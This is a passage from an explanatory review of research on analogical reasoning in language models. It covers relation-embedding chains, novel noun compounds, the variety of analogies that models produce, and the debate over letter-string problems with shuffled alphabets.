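RelBERT works less well for words with only an indirect connection. For example, an umbrella and a cloudy sky go together because clouds can bring rain and an umbrella keeps the rain off. Kumar and Schockaert (2023), in *Solving Hard Analogy Questions with Relation Embedding Chains*, therefore describe such a pair by way of a word in between:

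1. **Check for a direct link.** A small program scores how clearly RelBERT's vector expresses any relation at all, from 0 to 1. Kumar and Schockaert trained it on about 11,000 related pairs that GPT-4 had written and as many scrambled ones. It gives horse:pony 0.99 and farmer:slicker 0.10.
2. **Find words in between.** For umbrella:cloudy, the method looks for words connected to both, such as "rain". Some connections come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. The method adds others, such as cashier:grocery store, when the small program gives them a score above 0.75. It also accepts a connection to a close neighbour of the word, such as "cloud" for "cloudy".
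3. **Build a chain.** The relation becomes two RelBERT vectors in order, one for umbrella:rain and one for rain:cloudy.
4. **Compare chains.** Two chains are as similar as their less similar links. For each chain in the question, the method finds the best match in an answer choice, and it adds up these scores.

The tailor problem shows why both links have to match. With invented similarities, two answers might compare as follows:

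| Answer | Word in between | Likeness to tailor:clothes | Likeness to clothes:wardrobe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| potter:cupboard | dishes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| potter:kiln | pots | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A potter makes pots as a tailor makes clothes, so the first link of potter:kiln fits well. But people bake pots in a kiln and keep clothes in a wardrobe, so the second link lowers the score.

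Kumar and Schockaert also tried a condensed version that uses a small network to merge all the chains for a pair into one vector. They tested both versions on seven sets of multiple-choice analogies. They sorted the questions by how clear a direct relation the small program found in the question pair and in RelBERT's chosen answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | No clear direct relation | Clear direct relation |
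|---|---|---|
| RelBERT | 31.1 | 71.2 |
| Chains compared link by link | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Condensed chains | 42.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4 | 59.5 | 72.9 |

Chains help when there is no clear direct relation and hurt when there is one, as we would expect if joining links can substitute for a stored relation but is less precise. The details of the links also matter. On the SAT questions, a version that compared ConceptNet's fixed labels, such as "used for", scored 40.4 percent, while a version that used RelBERT vectors for the same connections scored 56.7 percent.

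The method constructs relations at degree 3, but its designers told it to look for a word in between, so this result doesn't show that a language model would learn to do the same.

### How good was GPT-4 on the hard questions?

GPT-4's lead is smaller than the averages suggest. The "hard" questions are those that were hard for RelBERT, for various reasons. For example, Yerevan:Armenia::Zagreb:Croatia counts as hard because RelBERT had no special training on names, although the facts are common in text. GPT-4 correctly answered 98.0 percent of the hard questions in the set that contains this one, and 90.5 percent in another set that is partly about facts and word forms. These questions belong to degree 1.

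Four other sets come from exams and educational material, and include indirect links such as shopping:bank card. Judging by their percentages, only 90 of their questions fell into the hardest group. GPT-4 got 45 of them right, the two kinds of chain got 38 and 40, and RelBERT got 28. GPT-4's lead of five to seven questions over the chains could easily be luck. The last set contains scientific and creative analogies between distant subjects, and all four methods scored between 19 and 24 percent on its hardest questions.

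Kumar and Schockaert note that GPT-4's scores could be too high, because it may have seen some of the questions in training, or too low, because a better prompt might have raised them. They asked it to explain its reasoning, so it could write down a word such as "rain" and then use it.

Newer models, especially reasoning models, probably do better on such questions. The Dutch experiment from the previous chapter doesn't show whether they do, because it measured the distance from one pair to the other, while Kumar and Schockaert's method addresses the distance between the two words *within* a pair. A model could handle one kind of distance well and the other poorly.

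None of these experiments varied the frequency of the whole pair separately from that of its links, so they can't show whether a model retrieved the connection or built it.

### New noun compounds

Two-noun compounds offer another test of rare pairs. English speakers put nouns together without stating the relation between them. Olive oil is made from olives, but baby oil is for babies. A reader who meets a new compound has to infer the relation.

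Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, asked GPT-3 to explain noun compounds in its own words. The prompt contained ten compounds with explanations, followed by the one to explain. Three people judged each explanation by majority vote, and they accepted 95.64 percent of GPT-3's explanations for 110 known compounds, such as "access road".

Coil and Shwartz collected 105 rare or new compounds. Most came from noun pairs that had appeared in books only after 2000. They took the 500 of these pairs that were rarest in C4, a large collection of web text, removed names and misspellings, and kept those for which they could think of a plausible meaning. They found the other compounds on Twitter. The judges accepted 83.81 percent of GPT-3's explanations and 73.33 percent of those written by people.

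This doesn't show that GPT-3 understood new compounds better than a careful person would, because the people were online workers whose pay depended on working quickly. Coil and Shwartz also found that the judges had rejected a fair number of reasonable human explanations.

Some of GPT-3's mistakes seem to come from answering by association. It once explained "chocolate crocodile" as "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", ignoring the chocolate. Siyan Li, Riley Carlson and Christopher Potts found a similar failure in 2022, when GPT-3 defined a "banana table" as a kind of banana.

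To find out how much GPT-3 was repeating its training text, Coil and Shwartz searched C4, a collection of web text, for every run of three, four or five words in GPT-3's explanations. Between 34 and 94 percent of the runs appeared there, depending on their length and the group of explanations. Correct explanations overlapped with C4 more than incorrect ones did for known compounds, but less for new compounds. Correct explanations supplied 97 percent of the matching runs for known compounds and 80 percent for new ones.

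Coil and Shwartz conclude that GPT-3 succeeded largely by copying definitions or parts of them. This is plausible for known compounds, but their own results count against it for new ones, because word sequences from correct explanations of new compounds tended not to appear at all in C4, the web text they searched. Overlap is also weak evidence of copying, since a sequence such as "in the shape of" is ordinary English. C4 is also similar to GPT-3's training text but not identical to it.

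Even a correct and original explanation of "chocolate crocodile" needs little construction. "In the shape of" is a familiar relation, and a model that knows about chocolate bunnies only has to replace one animal with another, so this problem belongs to degree 2.

GPT-4o, a newer model, also did well on invented compounds. Brunner and Pohle (2025), in *ChatGPT, what is a 'Glasanwalt'?*, gave it artificial German compounds of two nouns, where each noun has a typical pattern of interpretation. *Glasanwalt* joins the words for "glass" and "lawyer". "Glass" often names a material, which suggests a lawyer made of glass, while "lawyer" often follows a field of work, which suggests a lawyer for the glass trade. GPT-4o combined the parts in a stable way and clearly preferred the typical patterns, especially that of the second noun.

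Other researchers are less satisfied with current models. In *Enhanced Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation through Textual Enrichment*, Ye, Tu and Pustejovsky (2025) call interpreting compounds a persistent challenge, because text rarely states the relation between the two nouns. The test format may explain part of the disagreement. Many recent tests ask a model to choose a relation from a list, and Ye and colleagues complain that the descriptions on such lists are vague and that some compounds have several meanings. A model could explain a compound well in its own words and still choose the wrong label.

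### Do people favour frequent relations too?

If people also rely on the relations they have met most often, the same habit in a model would not be a sign of weak reasoning. Gagné and Shoben (1997) argued in *Influence of Thematic Relations on the Comprehension of Modifier-Noun Combinations* that people do. In their theory, about 16 basic relations, such as "located in", "made of" and "for", compete when someone reads a compound. The first noun gives an advantage to the relations it has had in earlier compounds. "Mountain" usually indicates a location, so "mountain goat" should be easier to understand than "mountain range", which is a range made of mountains.

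To measure how often each noun appears with each relation, Gagné and Shoben combined 91 first nouns with 91 second nouns and kept the 3,239 of the 8,281 compounds that made sense. They sorted these by relation and found that "mountain" indicated a location in 82 percent of its compounds. In their experiment, people decided faster that a compound made sense when its relation was common for the first noun. How common the relation was for the second noun made no reliable difference.

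Maguire, Devereux and colleagues (2007), in *A Reanalysis of the CARIN Theory of Conceptual Combination*, objected that the counts came from artificial combinations instead of the language that people read and hear. They sorted 3,501 compounds from the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of real English, and got quite different numbers:

| Noun and relation | Gagné and Shoben | British National Corpus |
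|---|---|---|
| "mountain" as a location | 82% | 51% |
| "servant" as what the thing is (servant girl) | 5% | 76% |
| "book" with its subject | 75% | 22% |

With the new counts, 51 percent of the compounds in the original experiment would have belonged in a different group. If people learn relation frequencies from experience, the counts from real English should predict their response times better than the old ones, but the correlation was −0.33 for the new counts and −0.34 for the old. Maguire and colleagues infer that frequency probably isn't what makes a compound easy. A mountain is a place, which could explain both why "mountain" often indicates a location and why people find that reading natural.

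The experiment had only 57 compounds, too few for two nearly equal correlations to settle the matter. The corpus counts were also hard to make. "Storm cloud" could be a cloud that causes a storm, a cloud in a storm or a cloud during a storm, and two of the researchers agreed on the relation for only 68 percent of a sample. This ambiguity is also a problem for the theory, which assumes each compound has one relation from a short list.

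Maguire and colleagues also found that the theory's formula hardly measures competition. In its simplest form, it is:

strength = p ÷ (p + p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

Here p is how often the first noun has had the right relation, and the other three terms are the frequencies of its strongest rivals. If p is 0.5, the strength is 0.5 whether one rival has the remaining half or three rivals share it equally, although in the second case no single rival is as strong as the right relation. Gagné and Shoben later transformed each term with an exponential function, but Maguire and colleagues argue that this function comes from models of distance, where a larger number makes a choice less likely instead of more likely.

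The pattern may belong to combinations of categories instead of single nouns. Maguire, Maguire and Cater (2010), in *The Influence of Interactional Semantic Patterns on the Interpretation of Noun–Noun Compounds*, start from earlier research suggesting this. For example, a place followed by an animal may suggest a location, whatever the place is. A reader could then easily interpret a new compound without having met either noun in that relation before.

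People seem to be sensitive at an early stage to how often words appear together in text. In *Integrative Priming of Compositional and Locative Relations* (Jones, Wurm and colleagues, 2017), 355 students saw one word and then another, and were timed on how quickly they recognised the second as a real word. They recognised "table" faster after "stone" or "patio" than after "nose". Co-occurrence predicted their speed at an early stage. Speed also depended on how sensible a phrase the two words make, as rated by other students. Co-occurrence and the sense of the combination may therefore both help people understand a compound.

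The dispute over "mountain" also applies to the thresholds in language models. Text often mentions a country together with its largest city, and each country has only one largest city. Either fact could make the relation easier to store in a simple form. Researchers can change what a model reads, which psychologists can't do with what their participants have read since childhood. Korchinski and colleagues did this on a small scale by deleting co-occurrence counts before building word embeddings. Merullo and colleagues only counted what was already in the training text, so a stronger test would train two models on texts that differ only in how often they state a relation.

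## When several relations fit, do models fall back on the familiar one?

Two things are usually related in more than one way. For example, London is the capital of England, its largest city and its financial centre. Most analogy tests hide this by accepting only one answer, but a problem with several good answers lets the solver choose. A solver that only retrieves stored relations should tend to choose the relation or comparison it has seen most often, even when a better one is available.

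A solver that can construct relations may still give the stock answer because it is quick and often good. Varied and fitting answers are therefore better evidence for construction than stock answers are against it.

### Four capitals, all correct

Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, built 1,210 multiple-choice problems in which every option shares at least one relation with the first pair. In one, the first pair is Washington:United States, and the options are Seoul:South Korea, Moroni:Comoros, Kingstown:Saint Vincent and Ottawa:Canada. All four cities are capitals, so a solver has to compare the other relations to find the closest match.

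Das and Balke prepared the problems in four steps:

1. **Pairs.** They collected 584 pairs linked by one of 20 main relations, such as "capital", "shares border with" and "place of burial". Both names had to appear together in at least five Wikipedia sentences.
2. **Relations.** They gave GPT-4.1 the Wikipedia passages that mention both names and asked it to list the relations between them. By hand, they removed duplicates, vague relations, opinions and outdated facts. This left about five relations per pair.
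3. **Salience.** They showed GPT-4.1 the relations in small groups and asked which was the most relevant and which the least. A relation's score is the share of "most" votes minus the share of "least" votes, plus a constant that keeps every score above zero.
4. **Options.** For each problem, they drew four options at random from pairs with the same main relation.

They then defined the right answer in three ways. *Ranked overlap* takes each relation that the first pair and an option share, multiplies its two salience scores, and adds up the products. *Context similarity* compares the Wikipedia sentences that mention each pair. *Typicality*, which is meant to find the most typical example of the main relation, compares the embedding of the first pair and its main relation with the embedding of each option.

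For the Washington problem, ranked overlap selects Seoul and typicality selects Ottawa. GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models agreed with each measure when they answered without further guidance. Guessing would give 25 percent.

| Model | Ranked overlap | Context similarity | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
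| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2 | 48.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

All four models agreed with ranked overlap about as often as chance would predict, and with typicality much more often. Das and Balke conclude that the models rely on shallow associations instead of shared relations. They also found that GPT-4 did much better than people on the SAT questions, which have one right answer. This suggests that a strong model can compare relations when the problem requires it.

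### Is Seoul the better answer?

Ranked overlap depends on which relations GPT-4.1 happened to list. Some invented scores for the Washington problem show how:

| Relation | Washington:United States | Seoul:South Korea | Ottawa:Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| is the capital of | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| contains the legislature of | 1.6 | 1.5 | not listed |
| is located in | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| is the largest city of | not listed | 1.6 | not listed |

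Seoul gets 2.2 × 2.0 + 1.6 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 7.43, and Ottawa gets 2.2 × 2.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 5.25. But Ottawa also contains its country's legislature. If Ottawa's list had included that relation with a score of 1.5, its total would have been 7.65 and it would have won. Because every score is above zero, each additional shared relation raises the total, so the measure favours pairs with long lists.

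The real relations don't settle the choice either, even for a person who compares them carefully. Like Seoul, Washington is not part of any state or province, while Ottawa is in Ontario. But Seoul is the largest city in its country, and Washington, like Ottawa, is not.

The typicality measure has a different problem. It gives higher scores to pairs that resemble each other, and Ottawa and Canada resemble Washington and the United States in many ways unrelated to being a capital, such as location. A model that agrees with this measure may therefore prefer typical examples, or it may prefer options similar to the first pair, which Turney's word-by-word score also favored.

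Das and Balke also tried a prompt that gave the models the first pair's relations with their scores and explained how to calculate the overlap. GPT-4.1's agreement rose only from 29.6 to 30.9 percent, although it had produced the lists and scores itself. It may have failed to follow the procedure, or it may have listed different relations for the options the second time. On 12 country and capital pairs, GPT-4.1's salience rankings agreed better with those of seven experts (0.79) than online workers' rankings did (0.56). Das and Balke did not give the 1,210 problems to people, so nobody knows whether people would choose Seoul.

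The models' explanations support the conclusion somewhat better. They often justified a choice by geographic closeness or cultural similarity and left out the relations meant to decide it. A written explanation isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but these reasons match the pattern of choices. A stricter test would change the first pair, for example to Canberra:Australia. Canberra is also a capital that isn't its country's largest city, but it is far from Canada. A model that chose Ottawa for Canberra:Australia and Seoul for Tokyo:Japan might be using size, closeness or both, so the test would need many such changes to separate them.

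### Analogies that models invent

A solver that isn't given a list of options can choose any subject for its analogy. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Yuanhao Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models sentences from three collections of analogies and metaphors, and asked each model to write an analogous sentence ten times for each one. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and five small open models. In one condition, the prompt also asked the model to be "as creative and diverse as possible" in its choice of subject.

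GPT-4o-mini then grouped the ten attempts by subject, so that car repair and vehicle maintenance counted as one. People agreed with 95 percent of the groupings in a sample. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues report an average of about two groups per sentence, even when the prompt asked for variety. For a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", for example, the models kept returning to books and quiet rivers. Grok 4.5 was the most varied, with an average of 3.5 groups.

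Their detailed results for the open models are a little more favourable. The table averages them over the three collections. GPT-4o-mini also scored the quality of each analogy from 1 to 5.

| Model | Subjects, ordinary prompt | Subjects, variety prompt | Quality, ordinary prompt | Quality, variety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
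| Phi-4-mini | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Asking for variety added about one subject over ten attempts and lowered quality by a third to half a point. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues also tried making word choice more random, which mostly changed the wording rather than the subject. With one such setting, Mistral's variety score rose from 0.33 to 0.53, but the number of subjects rose only from 1.97 to 2.27.

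Some of the drop in quality may come from the judge. GPT-4o-mini is also a language model, and it may score familiar comparisons higher because they are easier to recognise as valid. Human raters in the study by Liu and colleagues showed a similar bias, preferring the most obvious reading of a relation.

### Do all models have the same stock comparisons?

Models from different companies often made similar choices. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues compared the models using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The score for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.72. Most other pairs were also close, but Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet.

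The best-known example is the comparison of time to a river. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lists replies to the request "Write a metaphor involving time", and many of them begin "Time is a river". *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) quotes ten replies from two open model families, OLMo and Tulu, at successive stages of training after pretraining. All ten compare time to a river, including those from the earliest stage. The comparison is ancient and very common in books, so a solver that retrieves stored relations would be expected to produce it.

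Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that time is one of the least varied topics they examined, so the example makes models look more alike than they usually are. They also object to the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared replies to one prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, and any two sensible replies to the same prompt will look alike by that standard. A similar objection applies to the MAUVE scores, because all the models worked from the same source sentences. A better baseline would be how similar people's answers to the same prompt are.

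The sameness doesn't seem to come from memorising the test material. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues gave the models the beginning of passages from one collection and asked them to continue word for word. Even when given 80 percent of the text, the best model completed only 14 percent of the passages exactly. But this check doesn't rule out stock comparisons. A model that completes "don't judge a person" by comparing the person to a book is repeating a proverb, even if it has never seen the test.

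### Inability or default?

A model that uses few subjects may have few comparisons available, or it may have many and nearly always pick the same one. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues asked for a single sentence in each prompt, so every attempt was a separate request and the model had no way to avoid subjects it had already used.

Repeated sampling can undercount the comparisons a model has available. Suppose a model has eleven comparisons for time, and it picks the river with probability 0.8 and each of the other ten with probability 0.02. In ten separate attempts, the river is almost certain to appear, and each of the others appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. The expected number of different comparisons is 1 + 10 × 0.18, or about 2.8. A count of three is therefore compatible with a model that has eleven comparisons and with one that has only three. Asking for eleven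 comparisons in one reply would help to distinguish them.

The way a prompt directs the search also matters. Andrew Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to solve 50 biomedical research problems, with 50 attempts per problem in each of three conditions:

- **Direct.** The model looks for an existing method that could solve the problem.
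- **Other field.** The model first names another field with relevant methods, then looks for a method there.
- **Analogy.** The model first lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them. It then finds another field with similar relations, writes down which object corresponds to which, and uses this to look for a method.

In one analogy, a drug implant corresponds to a leaking underground tank, the drug to the leaking chemical, and healthy tissue to water that needs protection. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through an uneven medium. The model therefore proposed a method engineers use to predict how pollution moves through groundwater.

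Andrew Shen and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. A set of fifty proposals would score 1 if they were all identical and 50 if they were all completely unrelated.

| Model | Different fields: other field | Different fields: analogy | Vendi Score of methods: other field | Vendi Score of methods: analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
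| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2 | 15.4 | 6.2 | 11.2 |

When the prompt asked only for another field, the models named three or four different fields in fifty attempts. Listing the relations first led Claude and Gemini to name a much wider range of fields. GPT-5.2 barely widened its choice of fields, but its methods became more varied. Since the models did not change, much of the repetition without this step came from their default choices.

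The gain again had a drawback. Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of proposals and judged the one from the analogy condition more novel 78 percent of the time. They called 67 percent of the analogy proposals reasonable, compared with 86 percent from the other-field condition, though they often disagreed about what was reasonable. Some of the unusual ideas worked. In one analogy, the effect of a short pattern in a genetic sequence depends on its position, as the value of a chess piece depends on its square. A simple program that used this idea outperformed the standard simple model in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is evidence that the method can find useful analogies, but it doesn't show how often, because Andrew Shen and colleagues selected one promising proposal for each of their four trials.

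It is harder to judge how much of this is relation construction. The model assembled a description of the problem's relations and found a distant field that fit it, which goes beyond naming a familiar comparison. But the prompt told it to list relations and match objects by function, and every method it proposed had to exist already.

It also seems easier to move models away from their default in a single answer than across a whole set of answers. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas stayed within a shared range, mostly digital technology.

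### Are people more varied?

Liu and colleagues found that people's answers to open four-term analogies varied more than models' answers, but they compared many people with repeated runs of a few models. One person answering ten times, with no memory of earlier attempts, might also give the same answer, such as "river", nearly every time.

A group of different models is a fairer comparison for a group of people than a single model is. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models. The models' responses were much more alike than people's, even after Wenger and Kenett allowed for differences in the form of the responses. This is not surprising, because companies train their models on similar text, while people have more varied experience.

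Models can give similar answers to one another even when each does well on its own. The Divergent Association Task asks for words that are as unrelated to one another as possible. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) describes studies with conflicting results on whether models or people score higher on average. In one of them, "ocean" appeared in more than 90 percent of the models' lists, though each list may have been varied.

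None of these studies gave people the task that Yuanhao Shen and colleagues gave to models, so there is no human figure to compare with the count of two or three subjects. But on the four-term problems, people also fell back on familiar answers when several relations fit, and raters sometimes preferred the models' answers, including some that no person gave. For backdrop:vista::documentary:?, the models answered "reality", which a documentary represents as a backdrop represents a vista. People answered "film" or "story", which are categories that a documentary belongs to, and raters scored both lower.

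## Can models use an alphabet invented for the test?

The analogies in the previous chapters used relations that ordinary text states or implies, so a model could nearly always have stored them. Researchers can avoid this by inventing part of the relation. A simple way is to shuffle the alphabet, show the solver the new order, and then give an ordinary letter-string problem.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term *counterfactual task* for a familiar task under unfamiliar conditions, such as arithmetic in base 9. GPT-4 and three other models scored above chance on most of these tasks, but their success on the familiar versions seemed to depend partly on methods that didn't work on the unfamiliar ones.

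### One problem, worked by hand

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the alphabet into this random order, which several later studies reused:

| Places | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | x y l k w b f |
| 8 to 14 | z t n j r q a |
| 15 to 21 | h v g m u o p |
| 22 to 26 | d i c s e |

Suppose that x y l k changes to x y l w. How should t n j r change in the same way?

1. Only the last letter of the first string has changed, from k to w.
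2. In the new alphabet, w comes straight after k, so the rule is "replace the last letter with the next one".
3. The last letter of t n j r is r, and the letter after r is q.
4. The answer is t n j q.

Now suppose x y l k changes to x y l b instead. The letter b is two places after k, so r also has to move two places, past q to a, which gives t n j a.

This is a problem of degree 4, because the idea of a next letter is familiar but the order has to come from the prompt. Only two adjacent pairs in the invented alphabet, x y and o p, also occur in the ordinary one. A solver that used the ordinary alphabet would replace r with s and answer t n j s.

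Most of the studies use six kinds of problem, and not all of them depend on the new order.

| Task | Example with a step of one | Does the answer depend on the new order? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | x y l k → x y l k w | Yes |
| Next letter | x y l k → x y l w | Yes |
| Previous letter | l k w b → y k w b | Yes |
| Remove a repeated letter | x y y l k → x y l k | No |
| Fix the sequence | x y r k w → x y l k w | Yes |
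| Sort | x k l y w → x y l k w | Yes, but every letter is already in the string |

A solver that ignored the alphabet and only removed repeated letters would score about 17 percent on an even mixture of the six problem types, so a model with a low score may not have used the new order at all.

### GPT-3 on the ordinary alphabet

The dispute began when Webb and colleagues gave these problems in their ordinary form to GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, from 2022) and to 57 students. They included harder versions that altered the second string in up to three further ways, for example by reversing it or putting an x between its letters. Overall, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, so if the students had got 50 percent right, GPT-3 would have got 64 percent. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem (correlation 0.7).

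GPT-3 could also apply a letter rule to words. If a b c changes to a b d, then cold cool warm should change to cold cool hot, and GPT-3 did well on problems like this. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that it had an abstract idea of "next" that works in different domains. That may be right, but the order of the temperatures is common knowledge, so the solver has to apply a stored relation to a stored order, which is degree 2.

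Some evidence supports Hodel and West's objection that GPT-3's training data might have included such problems. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during the review of their article that a number of web pages discuss them. ChatGPT also gave examples when Hodel and West asked it for a "copycat problem", named after the program described in an earlier chapter. The ChatGPT result is only indirect evidence about GPT-3, because ChatGPT was trained on more text.

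### GPT-3 and GPT-4 with a shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West then gave GPT-3 problems with the shuffled alphabet and a step of two, 50 of each kind. It scored below 10 percent on four of the six tasks. It did about as well as on the original problems on only two tasks, removing repeated letters and sorting. In both, the string already contains every letter of the answer. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as they had on the original problems.

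This test changed both the alphabet and the size of the step. The larger step lowered GPT-3's scores on most tasks even with the ordinary alphabet. With the shuffled alphabet and a step of one, GPT-3 kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy on every task except "previous letter". It could therefore make some use of the new order, and part of its failure came from the larger step.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, kept the step at one and shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven different alphabets for each number. They also made two alphabets of ten symbols each. They tested 136 people and three models from 2022 and 2023. Across all the alphabets, people got 75.3 percent right, GPT-3 48.8 percent, GPT-4 45.2 percent and GPT-3.5 35.0 percent. People did about equally well in every condition.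 The models did worse with shuffled letters than with the ordinary alphabet, and much worse still with symbols.

The amount of shuffling matters because a small change leaves most of the alphabet intact. In the seven alphabets with two moved letters, 147 of the 175 neighbouring pairs (84 percent) are the same as in the ordinary alphabet. With twenty moved letters, only 11 of the 175 (6 percent) are. A solver that relied on the ordinary alphabet instead of the prompt would therefore often be right when few letters had moved and seldom when many had, while one that read the order from the prompt should do equally well in both cases. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B also falls as the alphabet departs further from the usual one.

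Some of the models' mistakes support the same conclusion. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes continued the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. About 39 percent of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined followed a different but valid reading of the problem, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's errors and 6 percent of GPT-3's. Counting these answers as correct would raise people's accuracy to roughly 85 percent and GPT-4's to roughly 57 percent, so the ambiguity of the problems doesn't explain the gap.

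The gap between people and GPT-4 was much smaller on harder problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) added the changes that Webb and colleagues had used, such as reversed strings. On problems with three of these changes, people got 26.0 percent right and GPT-4 got 19.5 percent, and both did about as badly with the ordinary alphabet as with a shuffled one. People's steady performance on new alphabets is therefore clearest when the rule is easy.

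### Was the obstacle counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list. They argued that language models are bad at counting. They gave Hodel and West's alphabet to GPT-4 in several conditions and to about 200 people.

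| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives only the answer | 21.7% correct |
| GPT-4 writes out its reasoning first | Better than this, but worse than people |
| GPT-4 can write and run computer code | About as good as people |
| The same system, told not to run code | 22.5% correct |

The last row is a control, which shows that the ability to run code caused the improvement, rather than some other difference between the two systems. GPT-4 used code without being told to, and only to find positions. In one problem from an earlier version of the study, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. Counting from zero, as programs usually do, GPT-4's code returned the positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 for the second. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves two places. The letter f is at position 6, so it looked up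 position 8 and answered k w b t, which is correct.

Doing about as well as people is a modest standard here. In the earlier version, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. The people in the study got 51.5 percent right with a step of two, noticeably worse than they did with a step of one. Hodel and West's students had done as well with the larger step as on the original problems, so human scores depend a good deal on who takes the test and how.

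Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet, where the right answer was always between −2 and 2. It was right 10.8 percent of the time, about half as often as someone guessing within that range would be. This result is their most direct evidence that counting was the difficulty.

Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, because a person can tell what follows r in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that r is the twelfth letter. They had also checked whether the models could find neighbouring letters in a new alphabet. GPT-4 gave the next letter correctly essentially every time, even for pairs that the shuffling had changed. On those changed pairs, it gave the previous letter correctly 97 percent of the time, and GPT-3 gave the next letter correctly 82 percent of the time.

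The two findings about GPT-4 are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. Lewis and Mitchell's check gives the model the relation ("next letter") to apply, while Webb and colleagues' check gives it two letters and requires it to work out the relation between them. An analogy needs both steps. In x y l k → x y l w, the solver has to discover that w follows k before it can look up what follows r. GPT-4 could apply the relation but seems to have failed to discover it.

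Whether this failure is evidence against analogical reasoning depends on whether we treat the first step as counting or as part of the analogy. For a step of two, the solver has to count, and a failure to count seems separate from a failure to see analogies. For a step of one, finding that w follows k is working out how A relates to B, which is half of solving any four-term analogy and hardly involves counting. The counting explanation therefore accounts better for Hodel and West's problems than for Lewis and Mitchell's, which all had a step of one in their simplest form.

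GPT-4 with code also made one kind of mistake that is hard to blame on counting alone. When a sequence had to grow by a letter two places further on, as in x y l k → x y l k b, it got nine of ten problems wrong. In those nine, it assumed a step of one without running code to check the interval. Webb and colleagues see this as another sign of difficulty with counting, since GPT-4 gave its only correct answer when it did check. But it also seems to have fallen back on the familiar rule, as models did when they had several relations to choose from. If it had noticed something odd about the example, it could have used code to check the interval.

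### Does turning letters into numbers avoid the test?

Once the code has found the positions, the problem looks quite different. Lewis and Mitchell give the example b f z t → b f z n, with p d i c as the string to change. Counting from one, this becomes:

6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10; 21 22 23 24 → ?

The answer is 21 22 23 25, which converts back to p d i s. Language models have seen many number puzzles like this one, so converting the letters to numbers turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one that the model may solve by retrieval.

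Webb and colleagues accept that this is what happens, but argue that people do the same. People often solve a strange problem by turning it into one they know how to solve, and psychologists regard this re-representation as part of insight. GPT-4 received only the strange problem and found the useful translation itself. Lewis and Mitchell reply that the translation goes against the purpose of letter-string problems. Hofstadter and Mitchell intended the problems to be solvable without arithmetic facts, such as that t comes eleven letters after i. Subtracting positions is a method specific to lists, while the problems were supposed to test a general ability to see one situation as another.

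Both sides have a point, but the position of each letter comes from the list in the prompt, whether a program or a person looks it up. No stored fact about the alphabet would give the right numbers. Judged by where the information came from, a solver that correctly converts the letters to numbers has constructed the order it needs, even if the number puzzle that remains is familiar. This doesn't show that the solver reasons like a person, because people rarely number the letters to find the next one.

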